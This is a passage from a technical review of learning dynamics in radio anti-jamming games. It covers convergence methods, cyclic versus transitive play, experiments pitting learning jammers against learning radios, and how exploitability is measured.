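For a radio, it also matters what counts as a game. In the two-channel model each slot is a separate game, so the radio would have to draw a new policy in every slot. If it drew one policy an hour, and that policy was "always B", the jammer would have most of an hour to exploit it. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) calls deep networks "inherently difficult to time-average", and much of the later research has tried to avoid the need. (Another option is to train a second network to imitate the average, as neural versions of fictitious play do.)

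### Updates that spiral inwards

In the plain gradient method, each side responds to the other's current position, but the other side moves at the same time. The extragradient method corrects for this by having both players take a trial step, measure the slopes at the point they reach, then go back and use those slopes to take the real step. In the two-channel game, this multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 − 4η² + 16η⁴) at each step. At η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 1.9 percent per step, whereas the plain method increases it by about 2 percent.

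Optimistic methods get a similar effect without the trial step. They use twice the current slope minus the previous one as a guess at the next slope. With the same step size, the distance in the two-channel game eventually shrinks by about 2.1 percent per step. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights brings the current policies, not only their average, to the equilibrium in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium.

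How long this takes is another matter. Cai and Kroer (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, compared optimistic gradient steps with optimistic multiplicative weights. For the gradient version, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds. For multiplicative weights there is no such guarantee. However long you are prepared to wait, there is some game with two actions per side in which the players are still a fixed distance from equilibrium at the end. The algorithm gives too much weight to old payoffs, which hold its policy in place after they have stopped being relevant. (Forgetting of this kind is useful, unlike catastrophic forgetting.)

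The bad cases may not be typical of jamming. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives much better bounds for optimistic multiplicative weights when some equilibrium uses every action, as it does when all the channels are worth using. Other variants make multiplicative weights more forgetful. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) introduced an extragradient-type method whose trial step can be very large. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) tested it on a single game designed to stall the optimistic version, and it converged faster than even optimistic gradient steps, although the large trial step adds regret.

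The third approach, regularization, is the easiest to combine with neural networks. It constantly pulls each player towards random play. If the pull on each player equals that player's distance from 1/2, the plain gradient step at η = 0.1 shrinks the distance by about 8 percent instead of increasing it. A pull less than about a fifth as strong would not stop the spiral at this step size.

The two-channel game makes this method look better than it is, because the method pulls play towards an even split between channels, which happens to be the equilibrium. Suppose channel B lost half its messages even when clear. At equilibrium, the radio would then use A, the better channel, only a third of the time, because the jammer would jam it two-thirds of the time. A pull towards 1/2 would make the radio use A too often. Designers can weaken the pull as training goes on, or re-centre it on the point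 where play last settled and train again.

Regularization seems to help in games much larger than these. Rudolph and colleagues ran 7,000 training runs on five games of hidden information, including versions of Liar's Dice and tic-tac-toe, some with tens of millions of possible situations for a player to recognise. More elaborate methods, built on fictitious play and related ideas, did no better than ordinary policy-gradient methods tuned with more regularization than is usual. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are much alike and that they tested only one method from each of the rival families. Still, the result suggests that some of the poor reputation of simple self-play comes from poor tuning.

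### Progress and circling in the same contest

Only some changes of policy are part of a chase. Better error correction helps a radio against practically any jammer, but switching from A to B helps only against jammers that favour A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) made this distinction precise in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

In games where both players choose from the same set of policies, let φ(v, w) be the score of policy v against policy w. A game is transitive if every policy has a rating f and the score is the difference in ratings, f(v) − f(w). A policy that beats the latest opponent then also beats every weaker one, so self-play produces steady improvement. A game is cyclic if every policy scores zero on average against all the others, so that wins against some opponents are offset by losses against others. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example.

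Every game of this type is provably the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a simple way to calculate the two parts. A policy's rating is its average score against the whole population. The transitive part is the difference between two policies' ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder. With a uniform population, the split is unique.

A radio and a jammer choose from different sets of policies, so the original theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split to any two-player game by giving each side its own rating. In the two-channel game, the term −2uv averages to zero over the opponent's possible policies, whatever the player does, so every policy has the same rating and the game is cyclic apart from the constant 1/2.

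Now suppose the radio's error correction rescues a fraction c of the messages that the jammer hits. The success rate becomes

(1 + c)/2 − 2(1 − c)uv

The first term is the radio's rating, which rises with c against every jammer. The second is the contest over channels, which matters less as c increases. A learning radio could improve its error correction while going in circles over its choice of channel, and its success rate would combine the two.

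*A-PSRO* (2023) reports that real games typically have both parts, and that gradient methods often get stuck in the cyclic one. Balduzzi and colleagues tested how this affects self-play in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by putting more coins on it. The final self-play agent did worse than populations of agents from three other training methods. But the collection of all the agents produced during self-play slightly outperformed two of those three populations, so training had evidently produced useful policies that the final agent no longer used.

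### Testing against stored opponents

Researchers usually follow training by plotting the current radio's score against the current jammer. Near the equilibrium, this curve barely shows the circling. At a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium, the success rate in the two-channel game stays between 49 and 51 percent throughout the circuit, and chance alone typically moves a rate measured over 1,000 slots by more than one percentage point. Yet at one point in each circuit the radio picks A 60 percent of the time, and a jammer that exploited this could hold the radio's success rate to 40 percent.

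The success rate can also stay level while both sides improve. Suppose both sides choose channels at random, and in each round the radio improves its error correction while the jammer adds just enough power to cancel the gain. The success rate stays at 50 percent.

You can tell the two cases apart by testing the current radio against old jammers. The middle column of this table continues the example of error correction and power, assuming that for each round you go back, the jammer fails to block another fifth of the messages it hits. The right-hand column uses the original game, with the players moving around a circle of radius 0.5. The players are saved every quarter of a circuit, and the test is run at a moment when the radio is always picking A.

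| Jammer saved | Radio's success if both sides are improving | Radio's success if both sides are circling |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
| 1 round ago | 60% | 100% |
| 2 rounds ago | 70% | 50% |
| 3 rounds ago | 80% | 0% |
| 4 rounds ago | 90% | 50% |

If both sides are improving, the radio does steadily better against older and older versions of the jammer. If they are circling, its results rise and fall with the jammer's age, and some old jammer beats it badly. A tester who had saved only the previous jammer would draw the wrong conclusion, because against that jammer the circling radio appears to have made more progress than the improving one. Balduzzi and colleagues make the related point that, in any finite set of opponents, a policy that seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

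According to *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), researchers who evolve competing populations have kept archives of old opponents for decades, partly for this reason. In a recent example, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), researchers used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, the model evolved a new champion to beat earlier ones. They then looked for cycles, defined as three champions where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Training each new champion against up to ten predecessors instead of only the latest one reduced the number of cycles by 77 percent.

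They also tested the champions on 317 programs written by people that weren't used to evaluate fitness during those rounds. On average, the share of these programs that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds, even when each champion had trained only against its predecessor, the setting with the most cycles. So you can't tell from the number of cycles alone whether the champions are improving.

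Security researchers have seen learners oscillate in a contest closer to jamming. In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) simulated an attacker trying to reach one computer on a small network while a defender strengthened its machines and watched for intrusions. Against an opponent that followed a fixed rule, the attacker soon settled on a deterministic policy and the defender on a mostly deterministic one. When both sides learned, the policies that settled were random, giving substantial probability to several actions in the same situation.

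The two learners didn't always settle. Hammar and Stadler trained an attacker and a defender for 10,000 updates in each of three versions of a network, drawing opponents from a pool of past policies to discourage overfitting. In the two versions with strong initial defences, the attacker's win rate steadied after about 1,000 updates. In the third, where defences were weak everywhere, it swung up and down by increasing amounts. Hammar and Stadler attribute this to each side overfitting to the other's latest change. The network's layout may also have contributed, because all the machines were equally vulnerable and the defender had to guess the attacker's route, much as a jammer has to guess a channel.

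The growing swings look like the outward spiral in the two-channel game, but they don't prove that the mechanism is the same. The curve shows only how current attackers perform against current defenders. Matches against the stored policies would be needed to tell whether old ones had become effective again. The steady curves are also weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because each is an average over five training runs, and runs that oscillate out of step can average to a nearly level line.

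There seems to be no published count of how often jamming researchers make this check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a radio and an intelligent jammer may both keep changing their policies throughout training, but they cite this as a reason such methods need so many episodes. Davaslioglu and colleagues tested a radio against a returning sweeper, which is close to a match against a stored opponent, but both of their jammers were scripted. The cycle of stopping, retraining and attacking again in Wang and colleagues' experiments would be a natural place to try the check with jammers that learn.

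## Experiments in which the jammer and the radio both learn

Wang and colleagues built the cycle of pausing, retraining and attacking again into their jammer to keep the radio from learning a new policy. The cycle did not emerge from play between two learners.

Their radio uses 16 channels, two of which are good in any slot. The good pair moves round the band in a fixed order, advancing with probability 0.95 in each slot and otherwise staying where it is. After training for 500,000 slots with no jammer present, the radio reached the success rate of about 95 percent mentioned earlier (a little over 85 percent with exploration). Picking channels at random would have succeeded in 12.5 percent of slots, so most of the radio's success depended on knowing the order.

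The jammer blocks one channel per slot and initially knows neither the order nor the radio's policy. Like the radio, it is an actor-critic learner. Its reward is highest when it picks the same good channel as the radio and lowest when the radio is on a good channel that the jammer didn't pick. It trained for 200,000 slots by listening without transmitting, so its training didn't cause the radio to change its behavior.

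### The jammer's cycle

The jammer starts transmitting at slot 2,000, and the radio's success rate collapses almost at once. At first both sides keep learning. The radio's usual channels fail, so it tries others, most of which are bad. If the jammer kept learning to follow the radio, it would end up on those bad channels too and might leave the good ones free. So once the success rate drops below 30 percent, the jammer stops learning and keeps jamming with its current policy.

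When the success rate rises back above 30 percent, or when 2,000 slots have passed, the jammer stops transmitting. The radio's old policy works again, and the radio soon returns to it. Meanwhile, the jammer reloads the policy it had before its first attack, retrains it for 200 slots by listening, and attacks again.

Against this jammer, the exploring radio had an average success rate of about 14 percent, barely better than picking channels at random with no jammer. Its success rate was 20 percent or less roughly 80 percent of the time. The success rate of a radio that didn't explore also fell sharply and recovered only for short periods. Wang and colleagues attribute these recoveries to the jammer choosing at random a tenth of the time.

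Much of the damage came from how the radio reacted to being jammed. In one version of the experiment, the jammer could transmit in at most 30 percent of slots, and it attacked only in the slots where it was most confident. If the radio had kept behaving as before, those attacks could have lowered its success rate by at most 30 percentage points, to about 55 percent. Instead, it fell to 34.6 percent. The additional drop of about 20 points must have come from slots in which the jammer was silent and the radio chose badly. A jammed channel looks like a bad one to the radio, so each attack misleads it about where the good pair is and corrupts its later training.

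When Wang and colleagues loosened the jammer's confidence threshold so that it attacked more often, the radio's success rate went up. They think the extra attacks were mostly unnecessary and made the jammer easier to predict.

This cycle differs from the chase in the two-channel game, where an old policy becomes effective again because the opponent has moved away from whatever used to beat it. In this experiment, the radio's old policy becomes effective again because the jammer withdraws, and the jammer's old policy returns because a rule reloads it from storage. The jammer doesn't have to learn anything new between rounds, as long as the radio goes back to its old policy during each pause. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether these two learners would cycle without the programmed pauses and reloads, but it shows that an attacker can exploit a defender's readiness to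 adapt.

### Three defences against one jammer

Wang and colleagues then gave the radio three defences, each of which started 400 slots after the first attack.

One approach uses feedback to control how randomly the radio chooses channels. The radio's network ranks the channels by how likely they are to be good, and the radio draws one at random, with higher-ranked channels more likely. It adjusts the odds according to its recent success, using a method called PID control. When it is doing badly, it favours the highest-ranked channels. When it is doing unusually well, it uses more of the low-ranked ones, because a spell of success probably means that the jammer is listening. This sacrifices some messages to spoil the jammer's training data. The approach raised the success rate from 14 percent to 39 percent, assuming the radio can tell whether a jammed channel would otherwise have been good.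 Without that assumption, the rate was about 30 percent.

A much better defence has the radio train its own imitation of the jammer, which is rewarded for picking the same channel as the radio. If the imitation picks the radio's first choice, the radio chooses a channel at random, using fixed probabilities that give its first choice less than a 50 percent chance. Otherwise, the radio uses its first choice. The imitation matched the real jammer's choice about 82 percent of the time, and the radio's success rate rose to about 90 percent. Changing the size of the imitation's network or the details of its reward made little difference. But the method assumes that the attacker is an actor-critic learner with the same goal.

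The remaining defence switches between two policies trained to be as dissimilar as possible. One mostly moves between neighbouring channels, and the other mostly skips them. With no jammer present, they succeeded in 80.5 and 71.5 percent of slots, so the dissimilarity lowers the radio's success rate even when it isn't under attack. Every 2,000 slots, the radio checks its success rate and changes policy if the rate is too low (below 40 percent, for example). Under attack, it succeeded in about 52 percent of slots on average. Wang and colleagues also nudged the two policies towards using the same channels, because if each had its own set, a jammer could learn a single policy that beat both.

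This last defence, the pair of dissimilar policies, can also help diagnose why a radio's success rate has suddenly dropped. The radio can't easily tell whether a jammer has arrived or the good channels have started moving in a different order. In the simulations, the pair still worked to some extent under attack, but its success rate fell to almost zero when the order changed. Wang and colleagues suggest trying the pair first, then switching to the imitation defence if the success rate recovers and retraining the radio if it doesn't.

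All three defences faced the jammer that had originally trained on the undefended radio. It could still adapt, but the researchers did not train a new jammer from scratch against any finished defence, the way Littman trained new opponents against his soccer players. If the jammer kept to its usual cycle, it would have struggled to catch up, because each round of retraining started from its original policy and lasted 200 slots, a thousandth of the length of its initial training.

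A new jammer might do much better. Suppose it knows which two channels are good and tosses a coin in each slot to choose which one to jam. Whatever the radio does, at most half of its messages get through. The jammer would have to keep track of the good pair, but the radio managed this in about 95 percent of slots while observing only one channel at a time. If the jammer could do the same, it would hold any radio, with any defence, to a success rate of roughly 50 percent. The radio therefore couldn't count on a 90 percent success rate, which it reached because this particular jammer coped very badly with the imitation defence.

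By the same reasoning, the feedback-controlled defence looks weak. It got 39 percent of its messages through, while a radio that had identified the two good channels and chose between them at random would get nearly half through against any jammer. In practice such a radio would do somewhat worse, because it would sometimes misclassify a jammed channel as a bad one and lose track of which two were good.

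### When retraining makes things worse

In a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021) found that a radio can fail completely when it keeps learning, which is the obvious response to a learning jammer.

The simulation had two transmitter–receiver pairs sharing four channels whose quality changed over time. A central computer trained a deep Q-network for 500,000 time slots and gave each pair a copy. The score was the two links' combined data rate, which averaged 8.4 bits per second per hertz without a jammer. The jammer could block two channels at once, at the same maximum power as the radios. It could also listen to find out which channels the radios were using, but not while jamming.

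The jammer pushed the combined rate below 1.5 after 20,000 slots of training, less than 5 percent of what the radios had needed. The damage was close to that from an idealized jammer that always picks the radios' channels, and much worse than that from one that picks at random.

The central computer then resumed training while the attack continued. The combined rate began to oscillate, and after several hundred thousand slots it collapsed because the radios had mostly stopped transmitting. With two of the four channels jammed, the two links often interfered with each other, so slots in which one of them did not transmit tended to score well. The network therefore learned to favor silence on both links. The oscillation may have been a chase like the one in the two-channel game, but the collapse was not, because the radios ended up with a policy that was bad against any jammer.

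For the defence, the researchers saved 72 versions of the network during retraining. They excluded those saved near the collapse and picked the eight whose channel changes had the least in common. The radios then used each of the eight in turn for 90,000 slots, with a little further training along the way. The combined rate rose above 5.

The recovery was large, but the resulting rate was higher than the undefended radios had achieved against a jammer that picked channels at random. The trained jammer would probably have done more harm by picking at random too. The radios also used the eight versions in a fixed order, so a jammer that stored a response to each version might have learned the rotation.

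In one run, the jammer's network started from unlucky random weights, got stuck on a poor policy and rarely picked the radios' channels, so the radios' rate rose sharply. Someone who saw only that run could easily have attributed the increase to the defence.

### The side that updates faster

In the follow-up, the defence relied on changing policies faster than the jammer could learn them. Zhang and colleagues built their radio around this idea, which they describe as "learning faster than the jammer".

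The radio has ten channels and can change channel every 10 milliseconds. A hop counts as a success only if the signal stays strong enough relative to interference for the full 10 milliseconds. The radio's input is a picture of activity across the whole band over the previous 200 milliseconds. Its network uses this picture to estimate the long-term value of each channel, as in ordinary deep Q-learning, and to predict the power on each channel during the next hop. The radio picks the channel with the highest ratio of value to predicted power.

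The prediction task probably speeds up learning because each hop provides ten correct answers, one per channel, while the reward gives information only about the channel the radio chose. The radio trains its predictions on only the latest 256 hops because older hops reflect policies that the two sides may have stopped using.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the new method against jammers with fixed patterns, such as a sweep. Hopping in a preset pseudo-random order succeeded about 65 percent of the time, deep reinforcement learning reached 97 percent, and the new method came close to 100 percent. It also needed about 80 percent fewer training episodes than deep reinforcement learning. The figure for hopping is about what one would expect from the sweep speed given for their later tests, because the sweep crosses two and a half channel widths during each hop and so touches three or four of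 the ten channels.

They then added a learning jammer that blocks three neighbouring channels at a time. In the main comparison, the jammer updated its policy once for every ten of the radio's updates. The new method beat plain deep Q-learning and a radio that used minimax-Q to aim for the equilibrium, each by about 10 percent. It also needed up to 70 percent fewer training episodes than standard deep reinforcement learning. It succeeded about as often as a method that models the opponent explicitly.

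Equilibrium play guarantees the radio only a minimum level of performance, so beating the equilibrium is less remarkable than it sounds. A jammer that updates a tenth as often as the radio is far from the worst opponent the radio could face, and a radio that learns the jammer's behavior should be able to exceed that minimum.

The most informative test varied how often the jammer updated. The radio's success rate was about 95 percent when the jammer never updated. It fell as the updates became more frequent, reaching 70 percent when the jammer updated as often as the radio.

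For comparison, a rough calculation gives the success rate a radio could guarantee in this contest. If the learning jammer is the only threat, a radio that chooses evenly among channels 1, 4, 7 and 10 succeeds 75 percent of the time whatever the jammer does, because no three neighbouring channels include two of these four. The sweeping jammer blocks three or four channels during each hop, which lowers the guarantee to between a half and two-thirds, assuming that both sides can predict the sweep and that any hop touched by a jammer fails. If the sweeper was also running when Zhang and colleagues varied the update rate, their 70 percent is only a little above what equilibrium play would guarantee, and the radio had lost most of the benefit of studying the jammer once the jammer kept pace.

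A slow jammer is easy to beat in the two-channel game. Suppose that every k slots the jammer moves to the channel the radio last used, and that the radio switches channels whenever it loses a message. The radio then loses one message in every k. Its success rate is 90 percent when k is 10, 75 percent when k is 4, and 50 percent when k is 2, which is no better than choosing channels at random. If the jammer also learned to anticipate the switch, the radio would do worse than if it chose at random.

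Speed also helps explain the other experiments. Wang and colleagues limited their jammer's cycle to 2,000 slots so the radio would not have time to settle on a new policy. In the follow-up, the radios went through their eight saved policies in half the time the central computer had spent retraining, which gave the jammer less time to learn each one.

However, Zhang and colleagues changed only how often the jammer updated, which is not quite the same as how fast it learned, since a learner can update often and learn little each time. A defence based on speed also requires the radio to keep learning. If its owner switched learning off, the final policy would be a fixed target for any jammer that continued to learn. The side with more computing power or better data has the advantage, and that could just as well be the attacker.

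### What each side can see

A learner also needs to know what its opponent is doing. Zhang and colleagues gave both sides the same information about the band and let the jammer intercept every acknowledgement, so the jammer, though slower than the radio, had at least as much information. Their radio never observed the jammer's choices directly, whereas the equilibrium and opponent-modelling methods they compared it with needed those choices as input.

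Perin and Badia (2023), in *Static and dynamic jamming games over wireless channels with mobile strategic players*, varied the information directly. Their radio is a receiver, and it and the jammer move along a line leading away from a fixed transmitter, with nine positions from 10 to 50 metres away. The radio's payoff is the square of its distance from the jammer divided by the square of its distance from the transmitter. The payoff is therefore highest when the radio is near the transmitter and far from the jammer, and zero when the radio and jammer are at the same position.

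When both sides could see each other's positions and moved at the same time, the radio's average payoff depended heavily on whether the jammer learned:

| Jammer | Single steps only | Steps of up to two positions |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Always moves towards the radio | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Follows set rules with some randomness | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Against a jammer that always moves towards it, the radio learned to alternate between the two positions nearest the transmitter, at 10 and 15 metres. The jammer was always one step behind, so the radio's payoff alternated between 1/4 and 1/9, which gives the average of 0.18. A learning jammer anticipated this kind of move and cut the payoff by two-thirds. With longer steps available, the radio could outrun the chasing jammer and its payoff rose to 0.67, but against the learning jammer it still got only 0.12. These averages come from ten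 independent runs and vary by only 0.01 or 0.02.

Perin and Badia also reversed the test by training a jammer against radios that didn't learn. In a more realistic simulation, with noise and a line 570 metres long, a learning radio achieved a data rate of about 0.67 bits per second per hertz, and a radio that moved at random achieved 0.24. A third radio followed the sensible-sounding rule of moving away from the jammer whenever it could, but achieved only 0.015 because the jammer learned the rule and trapped it. Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to Littman's test of a finished policy against a new challenger, although the researchers wrote the finished policies by hand.

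The radio did best when neither it nor the jammer could see the other's position. The jammer then spent most of its time 15 to 20 metres from the transmitter, close to the 16.7 metres that would be optimal if each side had to choose one position and stay there. The radio stayed mostly near one end of the line or the other. When positions were visible, the radio's average payoff was about 0.09 if the players took turns. It was roughly half that if they moved at the same time, because the jammer could then predict where the radio was going instead of following it.

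This was also the version in which the payoff kept oscillating during training. Perin and Badia attribute this to each player adapting to changes in the other that it couldn't see. So secrecy protected the radio, but it also made the result depend more on when training stopped.

Information may also explain a surprisingly low hit rate in a more recent study. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (Abdolkhani and Hamouda, 2025) simulates a small battery-powered radio that shares five channels with licensed users. In each time slot, the radio either harvests energy from surrounding signals or chooses a channel and power level and transmits. A learning jammer, which observes the full state of the simulation, picks one channel to block. After about 1,000 training episodes, the jammer was hitting only about 2.5 percent of the radio's transmissions.

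A jammer that picked channels at random would hit 20 percent of the transmissions of any radio that couldn't see where it was jamming. Either the trained jammer was eight times worse than chance, or the radio could see it. The second explanation seems more likely. The radio's inputs include an indicator of the jammer's activity in the current slot, and the rules of the model tell the radio to harvest energy when it is being jammed. (The text does say that the radio has no advance knowledge of which channels the jammer will choose, so the point isn't entirely clear.)

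Another result fits this reading. The radio's data rate was lower against the learning jammer than against a random one, even though the learning jammer hit only 2.5 percent of transmissions and a random jammer should hit 20 percent. If the radio can see and avoid the jammed channel, hits hardly matter, and a clever jammer does its damage by occupying the best channel and forcing the radio onto a worse one. The reported hit rate may also be unreliable, because it begins near 100 percent, when both sides should be choosing more or less at random among five channels.

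Some experiments also make generous assumptions about the jammer. The jammer in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* can listen perfectly on the same channel while it transmits, and it works out whether the radio has detected it by checking whether the radio's signal has disappeared. A real jammer would have to pick out that signal underneath its own much stronger one. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, by contrast, the jammer has to stop jamming to listen.

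### Repeated runs, other attackers and real hardware

It is hard to know how far to trust many of these numbers, because training can turn out very differently from one random start to another. Zhang and colleagues averaged five trials, and Perin and Badia ran ten. Neither Wang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, nor Abdolkhani and Hamouda report how many times they repeated the training. In the 2021 follow-up, one unlucky start made an otherwise dangerous jammer harmless.

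Most of these experiments also test the radio against only one form of jammer, which uses the same kind of learning algorithm as the radio or a closely related one. Two learners of the same design may share the same blind spots. This problem is clearest in the imitation defence, which trains a copy of the attacker. Wang and colleagues varied the copy but not the attacker. A jammer that learned by a different method, or kept a longer record of the radio's choices, would have been a better test of whether the 90 percent depended on the resemblance.

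Chen and Zhou tested their radio more carefully. They ran most of their simulations with 20 random seeds, reported confidence intervals, and used separate seeds to tune the limit on how much risk the radio could take. They also tried four kinds of jammer. With 12 channels, the most dangerous jammer hit an ordinary learning radio in 17.2 percent of slots and the most cautious version of their own radio in 10.8 percent. It would have hit a uniformly hopping radio in 8.3 percent, but that radio would have made no use of the better channels. However, their jammers predict the radio's behavior or follow set rules, and none trains against the finished radio.

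All the results described so far come from simulation. *Multi-agent Learning based Anti-jamming Communications Against Cognitive Jammers* tested a learning radio against a learning jammer over the air, using software-defined radios. The radio used the "win or learn fast" method, which takes small steps when it is doing well and larger ones when it is doing badly. The jammer divided its time between sensing and jamming, and used an algorithm designed to keep regret low.

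The learning radio performed 68 percent better against the learning jammer than a conventional radio did. The learning jammer performed 39 percent better against the learning radio than a jammer that didn't learn. *A Game of Jamming*, a science-fair abstract that appears to describe the same project, adds that the conventional radio also faced the jammer that didn't learn. Learning helped each side on real equipment, where signals fade and sensing is imperfect. But these are relative improvements, with no success rates to show how many messages got through, and the project had built both opponents.

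## Measuring exploitability

A radio's success rate against a jammer its own designers built is only an upper limit on its success rate against the worst jammer it could meet. Exploitability measures how far that worst case falls below the best success rate the radio could have guaranteed. Testers can calculate it exactly in a small game, but in a large one they have to train an attacker and measure the damage it does, so they will underestimate exploitability if the attacker is weak.

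### One side or both

Write u(x, y) for the success rate when the radio follows policy x and the jammer follows policy y, and v for the value of the game. The exploitability of the radio's policy is

exploitability of x = v − min u(x, y′)

where the minimum is over every policy y′ the jammer could use. The jammer wants a low success rate, so the formula for its policy is the other way round, with the maximum over every policy x′ the radio could use:

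exploitability of y = max u(x′, y) − v

Neither quantity can be negative. In the two-channel game, a radio that picks A 70 percent of the time gets through 30 percent of the time in the worst case. The game's value is 50 percent, so the radio's exploitability is 20 percentage points.

Adding the two gives a measure for the pair of policies, called NashConv:

NashConv(x, y) = max u(x′, y) − min u(x, y′)

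The game's value cancels out, so we don't need to know it, and in most large games nobody does. NashConv is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. It also doesn't depend on how the two policies do against each other. If the 70-percent radio meets a jammer that tosses a fair coin, half its messages get through, just as they would at equilibrium, but NashConv is 20 points.

The meaning of "exploitability" varies between papers. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) defines it as NashConv divided by the number of players, as do Rudolph and colleagues. With two players, this is the average gain of a worst-case opponent that plays each side half the time.

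### Ten channels and a jammer that covers three

Zhang and colleagues' learning jammer blocks three neighbouring channels out of ten, so it has eight possible choices, from channels 1–3 to channels 8–10. Without the sweeping jammer that accompanied it, the game is small enough to solve by hand.

As calculated earlier, a radio that hops evenly over channels 1, 4, 7 and 10 gets through at least 75 percent of the time. The jammer can prevent it from doing better by choosing with equal probability among the blocks 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 8–10. Every channel is in at least one of these blocks, so any channel the radio picks is blocked at least a quarter of the time. The value of the game is therefore 75 percent.

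| Radio's policy | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hop evenly over channels 1, 4, 7 and 10 | 75% | 0 |
| Hop evenly over all ten channels | 70% | 5 points |
| Hop evenly over channels 1 and 10 | 50% | 25 points |
| Stay on channel 1 | 0% | 75 points |

Hopping evenly over all ten channels would be optimal if the jammer could pick any three channels. But this jammer's channels must be adjacent, which makes the ends of the band harder to cover. Only one of the eight possible blocks includes channel 1, while three include channel 5. The uniform radio doesn't take advantage of this, yet Grekhov and colleagues' measure of unpredictability would still rank it above the optimal radio.

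The jammer can make the same mistake. If it chooses evenly among all eight blocks, it hits channel 1 an eighth of the time, and a radio that stays there succeeds in 87.5 percent of slots. The jammer's exploitability is 12.5 points. The NashConv of this jammer and the uniform radio is 17.5 points.

The radio with zero exploitability would still get only 75 percent against this careless jammer. Low exploitability limits what a radio can lose, but it doesn't mean the radio takes advantage of weak opponents.

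### Training an attacker when the game is too large

Timbers and colleagues estimate that a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and that Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers have calculated exploitability exactly for this form of poker, but doing so for Go is infeasible.

The alternative is to do what Littman did with his soccer players: freeze the policy, train a new opponent against it and measure how much the opponent gains. In principle the training would find a best response, but it usually stops short of one. If it produces the jammer ŷ, then

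v − u(x, ŷ) ≤ v − min u(x, y′)

because no single jammer can push the success rate below the minimum over all jammers. The left-hand side is the estimate and the right-hand side is the true exploitability, so the estimate is a lower bound. An attacker that pushes the radio below the value of the game proves that the radio is exploitable. An attacker that fails to do so may simply be a bad attacker.

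In the ten-channel game, suppose the radio always uses channel 10, and the new jammer happens to try only the blocks 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 during training. Every message gets through, so the estimated exploitability is 75 − 100 = −25 points, when the true figure is 75.

A negative estimate shows that the attacker fell short of a best response, which would never leave the radio above the value. Jamming researchers can easily check for this whenever they can work out the value, or even an upper limit on it. The imitation defence's 90 percent would fail the check, since it is far above the rough limit of 50 percent worked out earlier.

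Timbers and colleagues tested how much the choice of attacker matters on simple poker policies whose exact NashConv was known. Their attacker combines a learned neural network with a search through possible continuations, and uses the frozen policy to predict its replies. They compared it with local best response, an older method that searches only a short way ahead and evaluates positions by a rule of thumb. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of poker's two compulsory bets) per hand.

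| Frozen policy | Exact NashConv | Trained attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Plays at random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

Local best response missed more than a third of the random policy's exploitability. It did slightly better than the trained attacker against the policy that always calls, because its rule of thumb assumes that behavior. Its results also depended heavily on the setup. Timbers and colleagues cite tests against one fixed policy in which the estimate ranged from 496 to 3,763, depending on which bets the attacker could consider. In another case it ranged from −867 to 46, so the attacker sometimes lost money to the policy it was supposed to exploit.

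The trained attacker needed about 130 specialised chips per experiment. Testers with less access to the frozen policy can train an imitation of it and query that instead. This usually makes the attacker weaker, but its gains still give a valid lower bound on exploitability if they are measured against the real policy.

The bound applies to the attacker's true average, though, which a sample can exaggerate. In the ten-channel game, chance typically moves a success rate of 75 percent by about 1.4 points over 1,000 slots. If testers train 20 equally good jammers and report the lowest success rate, they will overstate the damage by about two and a half points on average. They can avoid this by retesting the chosen jammer on new slots.

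### Exploitability in electromagnetic contests

Two simulation studies of electromagnetic contests measure exploitability. *Automatic Generation of General Electromagnetic Countermeasures under an Unknown Game Paradigm* (2024) introduces PMAEC, a method that builds up a population of policies and learns how to weight them. The paper compares PMAEC with self-play and with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an established population method, on two types of map in a simulated combat arena. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of exploitability in the game's payoff units.

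| Method | Heterogeneous maps | Homogeneous maps |
|---|---|---|
| PMAEC | 0.0017 ± 0.0064 | 0.0186 ± 0.0079 |
| PSRO | 0.0464 ± 0.0130 | 0.0560 ± 0.0150 |
| Self-play | 0.0465 ± 0.0133 | 0.0558 ± 0.0151 |

PMAEC's exploitability is about a third of the other methods' on homogeneous maps and far lower on heterogeneous ones. PSRO is no better than self-play, so keeping a population was evidently not enough for the improvement.

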